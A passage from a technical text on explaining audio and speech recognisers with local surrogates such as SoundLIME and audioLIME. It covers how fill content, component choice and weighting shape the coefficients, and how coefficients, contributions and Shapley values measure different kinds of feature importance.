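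A year later, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, adapted the procedure to sound and called the result SoundLIME. For the recording of "see", it works like this:

1. Cut the recording into $d$ interpretable components, for example ten frequency bands.
2. Draw a random mask, a list of $d$ ones and zeros.
3. Make an altered sound that keeps the components marked 1 and overwrites those marked 0 with some fill content, such as zeros.
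4. Run the recogniser on the altered sound and record the probability of /s/.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more, and give each altered sound a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the masks.
7. Rank the components by the size of their coefficients.

Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if altered sound $x_i$ keeps component $j$ and 0 if not, and let $\pi_i$ be the closeness weight. The sixth step then solves

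$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(f(x_i) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2$$

This is the ridge regression used for global surrogates, with closeness weights added and masks in place of band energies. The coefficient $w_j$ estimates how much the probability of /s/ changes when component $j$ goes from absent to present, with a negative coefficient indicating a decrease.

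*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes this ridge version as the default in LIME's software. The original LIME paper used the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to pick a small number of components, then fitted those components by least squares. SoundLIME's first demonstration added components one at a time until it had three.

The default closeness weight for images depends only on how many components are missing. If $s$ of the $d$ components are absent, it is

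$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where the width $\nu$ is normally 0.25. With ten components, an altered sound missing one of them gets a weight of 0.98, one missing five gets 0.50, and one missing nine gets 0.02.

These weights make the explanation less local than the name suggests. The image version removes each component with probability one half, so with ten components about two-thirds of the masks remove four, five or six of them, and about 1% remove one or none. The altered sounds all come from the same recording of "see", but a typical one is missing about half of the recording's components.

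Mishra and colleagues used the method to compare two detectors of singing in music, a decision tree with 71.4% accuracy and a random forest of 64 trees with 76.3%. They cut one-second excerpts into ten segments of 100 milliseconds and looked at two excerpts in which the singing lasted only 400 milliseconds. In each excerpt, only one of the tree's three most influential segments contained singing, compared with two of the forest's in one excerpt and three in the other. They took this as a sign that the tree was responding to instruments and wouldn't generalise. That may be true, but three segments picked at random would include 1.2 with singing on average, so a meaningless explanation would look much the same as the tree's.

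### When a recogniser needs two bands

A small example shows what the fitted numbers mean. Suppose a recogniser gives /s/ a probability of 0.9 when frequency bands A and B are both present and 0.1 otherwise, and that a third band, C, makes no difference. There are eight possible masks, and the analyst runs the recogniser once on each, weights them equally and sets $\lambda$ to zero. Because the eight masks contain every combination equally often, the least-squares coefficient of a band is simply the average output with the band present minus the average output with it absent:

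$$w_A = \frac{0.9+0.9+0.1+0.1}{4} - \frac{0.1+0.1+0.1+0.1}{4} = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

$$w_C = \frac{0.9+0.1+0.1+0.1}{4} - \frac{0.9+0.1+0.1+0.1}{4} = 0$$

Band B has the same coefficient as A by symmetry. The average output over all eight masks is 0.3, so the intercept is $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.1$.

Now let the closeness weighting become narrower and narrower. The full sound keeps its weight of 1, and the masks that remove one band come to outweigh by far those that remove two or three. In the limit, the surrogate has to match the recogniser exactly on the full sound and on the three sounds with one band missing:

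$$\begin{aligned} w_0 + w_A + w_B + w_C &= 0.9 \\ w_0 + w_B + w_C &= 0.1 \\ w_0 + w_A + w_C &= 0.1 \\ w_0 + w_A + w_B &= 0.9 \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting each of the last three equations from the first gives $w_A = 0.8$, $w_B = 0.8$ and $w_C = 0$, and the intercept is then −0.7. The table compares the two surrogates with the recogniser. Each row covers two masks, one with C and one without.

| Band A | Band B | Recogniser | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, narrow weights |
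|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| present | absent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| absent | absent | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

With the default width of 0.25, the coefficients of A and B are both about 0.62. C's coefficient is about 0.006, so even an irrelevant band can have a slightly nonzero coefficient.

The coefficient of band A can be 0.4, 0.62 or 0.8 for the same recogniser. A coefficient of 0.8 is the drop in probability when A is removed from the complete sound. A coefficient of 0.4 is the average drop over all combinations of the other bands. B is already missing in half of those combinations, so removing A from them changes nothing.

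Equal weighting also fails to distinguish a recogniser that needs both bands from one that needs only one of them, a difference an analyst would probably care about. Suppose a second recogniser outputs 0.9 when at least one of A and B is present, and 0.1 when both are missing. Its average output is 0.9 with A and 0.5 without it, so A again gets a coefficient of 0.4, and so does B. Narrow weighting does distinguish the two recognisers, because removing one band from the full sound has no effect on the second, and its coefficients fall to zero. But an analyst who saw those zeros might conclude that neither band mattered.

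The ridge penalty also changes the coefficients. With the default $\lambda = 1$ and one run of each of the eight masks, the equal-weight coefficients shrink from 0.4 to 0.27. If the analyst draws 1,000 masks, so that each of the eight appears about 125 times, the coefficients shrink only to 0.398.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same recording give somewhat different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, without the ridge penalty, they settle down to fixed values as the number of altered inputs grows, and derived a formula for these values. Their paper is about images, but the proof only requires that the model's output is bounded and that each component is switched on or off by a coin flip. When all masks have equal weight, the limit is

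$$w_j = 2\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid z_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big)$$

Since each component is present half the time, the limit equals the average output with the component minus the average output without it, the same calculation as in the example. The limit is also linear in the model, so if a recogniser averages the probabilities from two networks, its coefficients are the averages of the two networks' coefficients.

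They also give a number of altered inputs that is enough to bring the coefficients within a chosen distance of the limit. This number grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, and at the default width the exponential alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in their experiments 1,000 altered images were enough to match the theory closely. But its dependence on $\nu$ points to a real difficulty. Suppose an analyst with ten bands makes $\nu$ very small to measure the effect of removing single bands. Only about ten of every 1,000 random masks remove exactly one band, so each coefficient would depend on roughly one altered sound, and it would be better to choose those ten masks deliberately.

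The both-bands example is a special case of a result that Garreau and Mardaoui derive for simple shape detectors, which output 1 only if every pixel of a shape is bright. If the shape extends over $p$ components and removed components turn black, each of the $p$ gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$ under wide weighting, and the others get about zero. With $p = 2$ and a jump in output of 0.8 instead of 1, this gives the 0.4 above. The coefficient does not depend on how much of the shape each component contains. If a recogniser needs all the hiss from 3,900 to 8,000 Hz, and an analyst puts a band boundary at 4,000 Hz, the band below the boundary gets the same coefficient as the band above it.

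Garreau and Mardaoui's description of the importance as evenly divided among the components is true for two components but not for more, because the total shrinks as more are added. Two components get a half each, but three get only a quarter each, for a total of 0.75, and with ten the total is $10/512$, or about 0.02. So an analyst who cuts a necessary stretch of hiss into ten slices may find that none seems to matter much.

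For a recogniser whose score is itself linear in the band energies, the limit is simpler. Let $a_u$ be the recogniser's own weight for energy $u$, $x_u$ the value in the recording and $r_u$ the value that replaces it. The coefficient of component $j$ is

$$w_j = \sum_{u \in j} a_u\,(x_u - r_u)$$

whatever the width of the closeness weighting. So LIME doesn't recover the recogniser's weights even in this easiest case. It multiplies each weight by the distance between the recording and the fill content. A band with a large weight gets a coefficient of zero if the fill happens to equal the recording there.

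The formula also holds approximately for smooth nonlinear models if $a_u$ stands for the model's average slope along a straight line between the original input and the fully replaced one. Garreau and Mardaoui checked this approximation by comparing the five highest-ranked image patches under each method. Their score was the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for Inception, an image classifier with 159 layers, compared with the 0.05 they give for random choices. The approximation is therefore a poor guide to the coefficients of a large network, though recognisers may differ from image classifiers.

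### What "absent" means

A text classifier can usually process a sentence with a word missing, but a recogniser that expects 80 band energies per frame can't process 70, so the analyst has to replace any values they remove. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe such replacements as stand-ins for removal and warn that they carry their own assumptions. A coefficient then measures the effect of having the original content instead of the replacement, so the choice of replacement can determine the result.

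Under the linear formula, the choice of replacement value can even change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a recogniser's score contains a band's log energy multiplied by 0.5, and that log energy is 8 in the recording. Replacing it with 0 gives a coefficient of $0.5 \times 8 = 4$, so the band strongly supports the prediction. Replacing it with an average value of 6 gives 1. Replacing it with loud noise at 10 gives −1, so the band opposes the prediction, even though the recogniser is the same.

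In images, the fill can also remove little information. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. They painted over all segments but one, using each segment's own average colour, and the network still gave the same class 77%. When they used black instead, the probability fell to 9%. In a test on 100 images, average colour removed less information than any of the seven other fills they tried, including several fixed colours and random ones. The gap grew as they cut the images into more segments, because a small segment tends to have nearly the same colour throughout. They advise against using average colour, which is LIME's default fill for images.

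The same problem arises in speech. The hiss of /s/ is fairly even across neighbouring bands and frames, so replacing a small patch of it with the patch's average energy would leave most of the hiss intact. The surrogate could then give the patch a coefficient near zero even if the recogniser depended on that patch completely.

Silence removes more, but it can also add information. The sounds /p/, /t/ and /k/ begin with a short silence while the mouth is closed, so a silent gap in the middle of a word may be evidence for one of them. Putting zeros into a spectrogram may not produce silence. Mishra and colleagues point out that zero can lie in the middle of a log mel spectrogram's range, in which case it makes quiet passages louder. If the analyst has normalised each band to mean zero, a zero represents that band's average energy.

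### Five fills for a singing detector

In a 2020 study, Mishra and colleagues measured how much the fill matters when explaining a nine-layer neural network that detects singing in music. The network takes a mel spectrogram of 1.6 seconds of sound and outputs the probability that someone is singing in the central frame. Its error rate was 8.4% on 16 test songs from the Jamendo dataset.

The first step was to find out how many altered sounds SoundLIME needs for stable results, because random variation could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the fill. The test ran SoundLIME five times on each of 400 excerpts, each divided into ten time segments, and counted how many different segments appeared among the top three across the runs. A perfectly stable method would give a count of three. The 2017 study had chosen 1,000 altered sounds as a reasonable compromise between stability and computing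 time. The new experiment needed at least 50,000, and even then the median count was four. A second dataset, of Japanese and English pop songs, gave similar results.

Drawing 50,000 masks is surprising, because ten segments allow only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different ones. Each mask comes up about 49 times, and with a fixed fill the network gives the same output every time, so the extra draws only even out how often each mask occurs. Running every mask once would have removed the sampling error with about a fiftieth as many network runs.

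The need for so many draws also suggests that the ranking is fragile. Under equal weighting, the random error in a coefficient is roughly $2r/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of draws and $r$ is the surrogate's typical error on a single altered sound. If $r$ is 0.1, the random error is about 0.006 for 1,000 draws and 0.0009 for 50,000. If the top three stabilise only at 50,000 draws, the third and fourth coefficients must often be nearly equal, so which of them ranks in the top three hardly matters.

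Mishra and colleagues then compared five kinds of fill: zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the average value in the excerpt, and random noise. They used 70,000 altered sounds per explanation. Their first comparison covered eight excerpts, four cut into time segments and four into frequency bands. In seven of the eight, no component appeared in the top three for all five fills. For one excerpt without singing, the top three segments were 4, 3 and 6 with zeros; 6, 9 and 1 with the excerpt's average; and 1, 0 and 9 with noise.

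Some of this disagreement was random. Filling with the lowest value in the dataset gave unstable explanations even with 70,000 altered sounds, so that fill was dropped. In a repeat comparison of the other four fills on 1,800 excerpts, the top three components still changed. Explanations that used the excerpt's average came closest to those that used zeros, while explanations that used noise often had no component in common with those that used zeros.

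To choose the best fill, they used separate vocal and instrumental recordings of 50 songs to make 2,000 excerpts, each with singing in three of its ten time segments and instruments in the other seven. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the network detected singing and checked whether SoundLIME's top three segments were the three with vocals.

| Fill content | All three segments match | At least two match |
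|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zeros | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Random noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random choice of three segments | 0.8% | 18.3% |

The last row is calculated from the 120 ways to choose three segments out of ten. All four fills did far better than chance, so the coefficients contain information about where the singing was. But even with the best fill, about two-thirds of the explanations named at least one segment without singing. Mishra and colleagues recommend the excerpt's average as the fill for temporal explanations. This is consistent with Sokol and Flach's warning about filling each segment with its own average, because the average of the whole excerpt does remove a loud segment's loudness.

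The low rate of exact matches may not be due to a flaw in SoundLIME. Mishra and colleagues note that the network was trained on singing mixed with instruments, whereas the vocal segments in the test contained singing alone. The network missed the singing in about two-thirds of the 2,000 excerpts, so the test sounds were clearly difficult for it. Its task was also to detect singing in the central frame, and there is no obvious reason it would give equal weight to vocals at the edges of the excerpt. A faithful explanation might therefore leave out one of the three vocal segments.

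That is also a problem for the selection method, which favours whichever fill makes the network appear to respond to singing. If a network relied on drums, a fill that revealed this would score worse than one that hid it. The method therefore selects for plausibility, as defined earlier. Similarly, an analyst of "see" who tried several fills and kept the one with the largest coefficients above 4,000 Hz would get the answer that phonetics predicts, regardless of which frequencies the recogniser used.

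Mishra and colleagues expect other explanation methods that cover up parts of the input to be similarly sensitive to the choice of fill. The formula for linear models applies to any input, not just music, so researchers who use local surrogates on phoneme or emotion recognisers face the same choice. The rates in the table come from one singing detector, though, and the best fill for speech could be different.

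### Time segments, frequency bands, sources and words

The analyst also chooses what to switch on and off, which determines what the explanation can describe. SoundLIME offers three options: time segments, frequency components, and blocks of the spectrogram limited in both time and frequency. Time segments are easy to check by ear, although Mishra and colleagues found that they need to last at least 100 milliseconds to be clearly audible. Like explanations based on the raw waveform, they don't distinguish frequencies. Blocks cover both time and frequency, but there are many more of them. A grid of ten time segments and ten frequency bands has 100 blocks and about $10^{30}$ possible masks, which is too many to run.

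The 2017 study used a coarser grid of 24 blocks on an earlier version of the singing detector. Across 1,349 excerpts, the three highest-ranked blocks contained on average 46.5% of the points that a gradient-based method marked as important. Three random blocks would contain about 12.5% if the points were evenly spread. But the overlap varied between excerpts, from below 10% to 100%. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the linear model fits badly where the network is strongly nonlinear.

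A model can depend on a property that isn't confined to any one block. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No set of image patches can explain this classification, because the tone covers the whole photograph. A speech counterpart would be an emotion recogniser that responds to the overall pitch of a voice.

Sound also differs from images in that its sources overlap. A singer and a guitar can occupy the same part of a spectrogram, so removing a block removes some of both. Instead of blocks, *audioLIME* (2020) uses the outputs of a source-separation program, which splits a recording into tracks such as vocals, drums and bass. To remove a component, the analyst leaves its track out of the mix. People can still listen to every altered version, and the analyst does not have to choose values to replace the removed part.

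In a longer paper on the same method, *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) tested it on classifiers with a known fault. They trained networks to tell guitar music from piano music, using recordings in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. Accuracy was 99.9% on new music with the same arrangement but fell to 12.6% when they moved the drums to the piano pieces, so the networks had evidently learned to detect drums. For piano pieces misclassified as guitar, drums had the surrogate's largest coefficient at least 99% of the time, whichever of several separation programs was used.

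This is better evidence than a comparison with the location of the singing, because the experimenters had good independent reasons to think the networks used drums. But it was an easy case, with one dominant cue and only a handful of components. With so few components, Haunschmid and colleagues could run every mask, between 16 and 64 per explanation, which eliminates variation between runs. Earlier work had used about 300 components and 50,000 altered sounds per explanation.

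Haunschmid and colleagues say the approach could extend to speech with a suitable separation program. For the recording of "see", the components might be the voice and the background noise, and the surrogate could show whether the recogniser's /s/ came from background hiss. It couldn't show which frequencies of the voice mattered unless the analyst also split the voice into frequency bands. The explanation would also depend on the separation program putting all of the speaker's hiss in the voice track. Haunschmid and colleagues leave to future work a systematic study of how separation quality affects the explanations.

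For spoken commands, whole words may be the more useful components. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, object that the results of SoundLIME's equal time segments can depend on their length, and that such segments ignore word boundaries. They use a speech recogniser to find where each word starts and ends, overwrite one word at a time with zeros, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

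$$r_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } j)$$

They don't fit a surrogate, but these scores equal the coefficients that a surrogate with the same components and fill would have in the limit of narrow weighting. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", a model based on wav2vec 2.0 correctly identified the action (increase), the object (heat) and the location (bedroom). The scores were:

| Prediction | turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
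|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The largest score in each row belongs to the word one would expect. But the scores for "increase" add up to 1.215, and a probability can't fall by more than 1, so the effects of the words can't be additive. As with bands A and B under narrow weighting, some of the words must matter jointly, and each gets credit for the same loss. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that masking one word at a time misses such combined effects. "The" also scores slightly higher than "turn" for the action, which is odd. Perhaps the cut clipped the end of "up". Or the sudden silence after "up" may have disrupted the prediction, which would again make the fill responsible.

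They also score paralinguistic features, meaning properties of how someone speaks or how the recording sounds, as opposed to the words. They can't delete pitch as they would a segment, so they change the whole recording in several steps and average the fall in probability. For the same command, added noise lowered the probability of "bedroom" by 0.97 on average, while lowering or raising the pitch changed it by 0.02 at most. The noise score differs in meaning from the word scores because the original recording didn't contain the added noise. A high score means that noise would disrupt the prediction, not that the model used noise to make it. The low scores for pitch apply only to the range of pitch changes they tried.

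Fucci and colleagues argue that researchers should score the smallest units first and combine the scores into phonemes or words afterwards, rather than choosing words as the unit from the start. Recognisers process speech in short frames or samples, and nobody knows whether they rely on stretches longer or shorter than a word. Scoring small units first avoids building human expectations into the explanation, but combining the scores can fail for a local surrogate with wide weighting. Garreau and Mardaoui's result implies that if a word consists of ten slices and the recogniser needs all of them, the slices' coefficients add up to about 0.02. Removing the whole word as one component would give it a coefficient of 1.

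## What it can mean for a spectral feature to be important

An analyst might use a linear surrogate for a recogniser's /s/ score to judge which of two frequency bands is more important. The obvious way is to compare their coefficients, but statisticians argued over this method long before anyone applied it to recognisers. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reviews seven simple measures of importance for linear models and several elaborate ones, and finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of them. Part of the difficulty is that "important" has several meanings. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) asks "importance for what purpose?" of people who read importance from the size of a coefficient.

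### Five measures for two bands

The meanings come apart even in the easiest case, where the recogniser's score really is linear and the two bands vary independently:

$$s = w_0 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the levels of the two bands in decibels, a unit of log energy. Across the dataset, the standard deviation is 1 dB for band 1 and 10 dB for band 2. In the recording the analyst wants to explain, band 1 is at its average level and band 2 is 20 dB above its average.

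The coefficient $w_j$ is the change in output per unit of feature $j$. One extra decibel in band 1 raises the score by 0.5, and one extra decibel in band 2 raises it by 0.1, so band 1 is five times as important by this measure.

When feature $j$ increases by one standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the score changes by $w_j\sigma_j$. This change is 0.5 for band 1 and 1 for band 2. It is smaller for band 1, even though the score is more sensitive to that band, because band 1 varies very little.

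A feature's contribution to one particular output is $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average. In this recording, band 1 contributes 0 and band 2 contributes 2. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) gives the everyday example of explaining that a house's above-average size added 50,000 to its predicted price. Contributions change from sound to sound. If band 1 were 2 dB above its average and band 2 were at its average, band 1 would contribute 1 and band 2 would contribute 0.

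The loss when a feature is removed is the error that results from replacing it with its average in every sound. In each sound the error equals the feature's contribution, so the mean squared error is $w_j^2\sigma_j^2$, or 0.25 for band 1 and 1 for band 2. The score's total variance is 1.25. Without band 1, a linear model could still account for 80% of it, and without band 2 only 20%. *Feature Importance* (2023) gives a general formula for linear models:

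$$w_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \text{all other features}]\big)^2\Big]$$

Only the part of a band that the other bands can't predict counts towards its loss. Independent bands can't predict each other, so for them the formula reduces to $w_j^2\sigma_j^2$.

The remaining measure is statistical association with the true class, meaning whether a band's level differs between real /s/ sounds and other sounds. The recogniser's weights don't determine this association. Band 1's level might have the same distribution in both groups, and the recogniser could still give the band a weight of 0.5 because the level differed between the groups in the training recordings.

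| Measure | Formula | Band 1 | Band 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per unit | $w_j$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change per standard deviation | $w_j\sigma_j$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution to this output | $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Loss when removed | $w_j^2\sigma_j^2$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Association with the true class | correlation of $x_j$ with the label | depends on the labels | depends on the labels |

For independent features, the loss is the square of the change per standard deviation, so both measures rank the bands in the same order. In an earlier article, Grömping writes that when features are uncorrelated, the question of relative importance is simple and has a unique answer. That answer divides up the variance, giving 20% to band 1 and 80% to band 2. But it only shows which band accounts for more of the variation across a dataset. Someone asking about a single recording, or about the effect of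 one decibel, needs a different number.

A feature's association with the class is also linked to its coefficient, though a surrogate weakens the link. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) notes that standardised coefficients equal plain correlations when the features are uncorrelated. The standardised coefficient here is $w_j\sigma_j$ divided by the standard deviation of the target. For a linear model fitted to true labels, it would therefore be the feature's correlation with the label. A surrogate's standardised coefficients, 0.45 and 0.89 in the example, are instead correlations with the recogniser's output, so they match the association with real /s/ sounds only to the extent that the recogniser is right.

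Grömping also describes the political scientist Christopher Achen's distinction between theoretical, dispersion and level importance. Theoretical importance is the raw coefficient, provided the feature has a natural scale. Dispersion importance is the standardised coefficient, which Achen thought people seldom wanted to know. Level importance is the coefficient times the feature's mean. It resembles a contribution but is measured from zero instead of the average, which is a problem for decibels because their zero point is a convention. If the two bands average 60 and 50 dB, their level importances are 30 and 5. If the reference level were 60 dB higher, the same sounds would give 0 and −1.

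### Contributions and Shapley values

The contribution $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ has a second justification from game theory. An analyst can compute the Shapley values that Ben-Amor and colleagues used for voices by revealing the features one at a time and averaging what each one adds over every possible order. Let $v(S)$ be the expected score when the levels of the bands in the set $S$ are known and the others are not. With $d$ bands in all, the Shapley value of band $j$ is

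$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the bands in $S$ come before band $j$, and these shares sum to one. For a linear score with independent bands,

$$v(S) = w_0 + \sum_{k\in S} w_k x_k + \sum_{k\notin S} w_k \mu_k$$

Revealing band $j$ replaces $w_j\mu_j$ with $w_jx_j$ and changes nothing else. The difference in square brackets is therefore $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ for every $S$, and so is the average:

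$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state this result for SHAP, their widely used method for estimating Shapley values, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it. In the example, the Shapley values are 0 and 2, which add up to the difference between this recording's score and the average score. To recover the recording's score, the Shapley values must therefore be added to the average score. Lundberg and Lee add them to the intercept $w_0$ instead, which is right only if every feature has a mean of zero.

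The proof needs independence because of how $v(S)$ treats the unknown bands. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The interventional version draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values, and the linear formula always holds. The observational version draws them from their distribution given the known values, and the formula holds only if the features are independent. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), two features are highly correlated and one has a coefficient of zero. The observational version gives that feature as much credit as the one the model uses.

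Shapley values also depend on which model output is being explained, even when the features are independent. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate values for a model's underlying score, its probability and its final decision. Learning a feature's value shifts the expected score and reduces the uncertainty about it, and that reduction also affects the expected probability. Suppose the average score in the two-band example is 1, both bands are normally distributed, and the recogniser converts scores to probabilities with the normal distribution's S-shaped curve. The Shapley values for the probability are then about 0.0075 for band 1 and 0.244 for band 2, so band 1 gets a little credit even though its level is average.

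Local surrogates give contributions of this kind. For a linear recogniser, LIME's coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fill content is each band's average over the dataset. So "coefficient" refers to different quantities in global and local surrogates. A global surrogate of the two-band recogniser has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1, while a local one for this recording has coefficients of 0 and 2. An analyst who compared them might conclude that the recogniser treated this recording unusually, even though both surrogates reproduce the recogniser perfectly.

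For nonlinear recognisers, LIME's coefficients generally differ from Shapley values, because LIME weights the altered sounds differently. Lundberg and Lee derive the weights that would make the two agree. For a mask that keeps $m$ of $d$ components, the weight is

$$\pi(m) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\,m\,(d-m)}$$

Shapley weighting gives infinite weight to the complete sound and the fully replaced one, which forces the surrogate to match the recogniser exactly on both. With ten components, a mask that keeps or removes just one gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. This solves the problem LIME has when a necessary stretch of hiss is cut into ten slices. The slices' coefficients add up to only about 0.02 under equal weighting, but their Shapley values are 0.1 each and add up to 1.

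### Changing the sound itself

A sound engineer might ask how turning up one of the bands would change the score. This is a causal question, and for a linear recogniser the answer is the change per unit. Raising band $j$ by $\Delta$ decibels changes the score by $w_j\Delta$, so a 6 dB boost adds 3 to the score if applied to band 1 and 0.6 if applied to band 2. But 6 dB is six standard deviations for band 1. With a real recogniser, few if any of the sounds used to fit the surrogate would have had band 1 at such a level, so the coefficient might predict the effect of the boost poorly.

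Speakers can't adjust a single band the way an equaliser can. Someone who talks louder might raise band 1 by 2 dB and band 2 by 5 dB, which adds $0.5\times 2 + 0.1\times 5 = 1.5$ to the score. To predict this effect, the analyst needs to know how much talking louder changes each band, and the surrogate doesn't contain that information.

Changing a recording does not change its true class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* against assuming that if a change alters a model's output, it will also alter the thing the model is meant to predict. In their example, treating a symptom may change a diagnostic model's output without affecting the condition that causes the symptom. Similarly, filtering a recording of "see" may stop the recogniser from outputting /s/, but the speaker still said /s/.

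### Who reads weights as importance, and in which sense

Many researchers treat a linear model's weights as importance scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why a linear model is interpretable: its features correspond to measurements, each parameter is a positive or negative contribution of its feature to the prediction, and the model adds the terms together. They design neural networks that behave like a linear model around each input, with coefficients that vary slowly from one input to the next, and use those coefficients as relevance scores.

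Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, however, test their feature scores by checking whether removing higher-scored features lowers the predicted class's probability more. For the two-band recogniser, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.1, but the recogniser's score drops by 0 and 2 when averages replace the removed content. The correlation is −1, so correct coefficients would fail the test completely. The conflict disappears if every feature is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent) and removal means setting it to 0, because a present feature's coefficient is then also the loss from removing it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe their features as degrees to which something is present, and their interpretation suits such features much better than decibels.

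*On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations* (Rautenberg, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2023) contains a similar slip. The study examined a neural network that summarises a speaker's voice in 64 numbers. The researchers trained models to predict acoustic properties from these numbers, and their best models for average pitch reached an $R^2$ of 0.97. They then wanted to know which numbers contained the pitch information. In their derivation for linear models, they equate the Shapley value with the regression slope and leave out the factor $x_j-\mu_j$. By their formula, band 1 would always have a Shapley value of 0.5, even in a recording where its level is average.

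The slip doesn't affect their results, because they estimated the Shapley values with Lundberg and Lee's method instead of using the formula. They averaged the absolute values over 3,000 utterances and found that the information about pitch was spread widely over the 64 numbers. The averaging also changes the kind of importance they measured. For a linear model with independent, normally distributed features, the average absolute contribution is

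$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|w_j(x_j-\mu_j)\big| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;|w_j|\,\sigma_j \approx 0.8\,|w_j|\,\sigma_j$$

This is the change per standard deviation multiplied by a constant, and it is 0.4 for band 1 and 0.8 for band 2. A chart of average Shapley values would therefore show band 2 as twice as important as band 1, while a chart of the coefficients would show band 1 as five times as important as band 2.

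*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls the t-statistic, a coefficient divided by its standard error, a natural measure of importance in a linear model. If the features are independent, it too ranks them by $w_j\sigma_j$, because the standard error is inversely proportional to $\sigma_j$. But the t-statistic also grows with the number of examples, so an analyst can make the t-statistics of both bands very large just by running the recogniser on more sounds.

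*Characterizing and comparing external measures for the assessment of cluster analysis* (2021) uses squared standardised coefficients to measure importance. If the features are independent, each squared coefficient is that feature's share of the variance. This is a sensible choice when researchers can make the features uncorrelated, as in a planned experiment. The paper also warns that similar coefficients don't by themselves show that two features are equally important, and it tests whether the difference between the coefficients is statistically significant.

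Haufe and colleagues propose a further requirement, that a method should give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the true target. They point out that linear models can fail this requirement. However, they accept that people need different things from an explanation. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. A doctor who wants to know whether a detector relies on signs of disease also needs to know how those features relate to the disease. With the Alzheimer's detector that worked from silence, the developer would want silence to count as important because the detector depended on it, but the doctor would be wrong to read it as a symptom.

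### Four premises, and the problem of scale

The step from "this band has a large coefficient" to "this band is important" depends on four premises:

1. The surrogate matches the recogniser on the sounds in question.
2. The data determine the surrogate's coefficients well.
3. The features are on comparable scales.
4. The coefficient measures the kind of importance that the analyst is asking about.

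The two-band example has an exactly linear score and independent bands, so it satisfies the premises about matching and well-determined coefficients. Whether it satisfies the last premise depends on which row of the table the analyst means. The premise about scale still has to be checked.

A raw coefficient depends on the unit of its feature. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The coefficient is 0.024 for height in inches, 0.00096 for height in millimetres and 1,549 for height in miles. Band energies that share a unit don't have this problem. Changing them all from decibels to natural logarithms of energy multiplies every coefficient by about 4.3 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if a surrogate also includes pitch in hertz or voice irregularity in per cent, its features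 have no common unit, so its raw coefficients aren't comparable.

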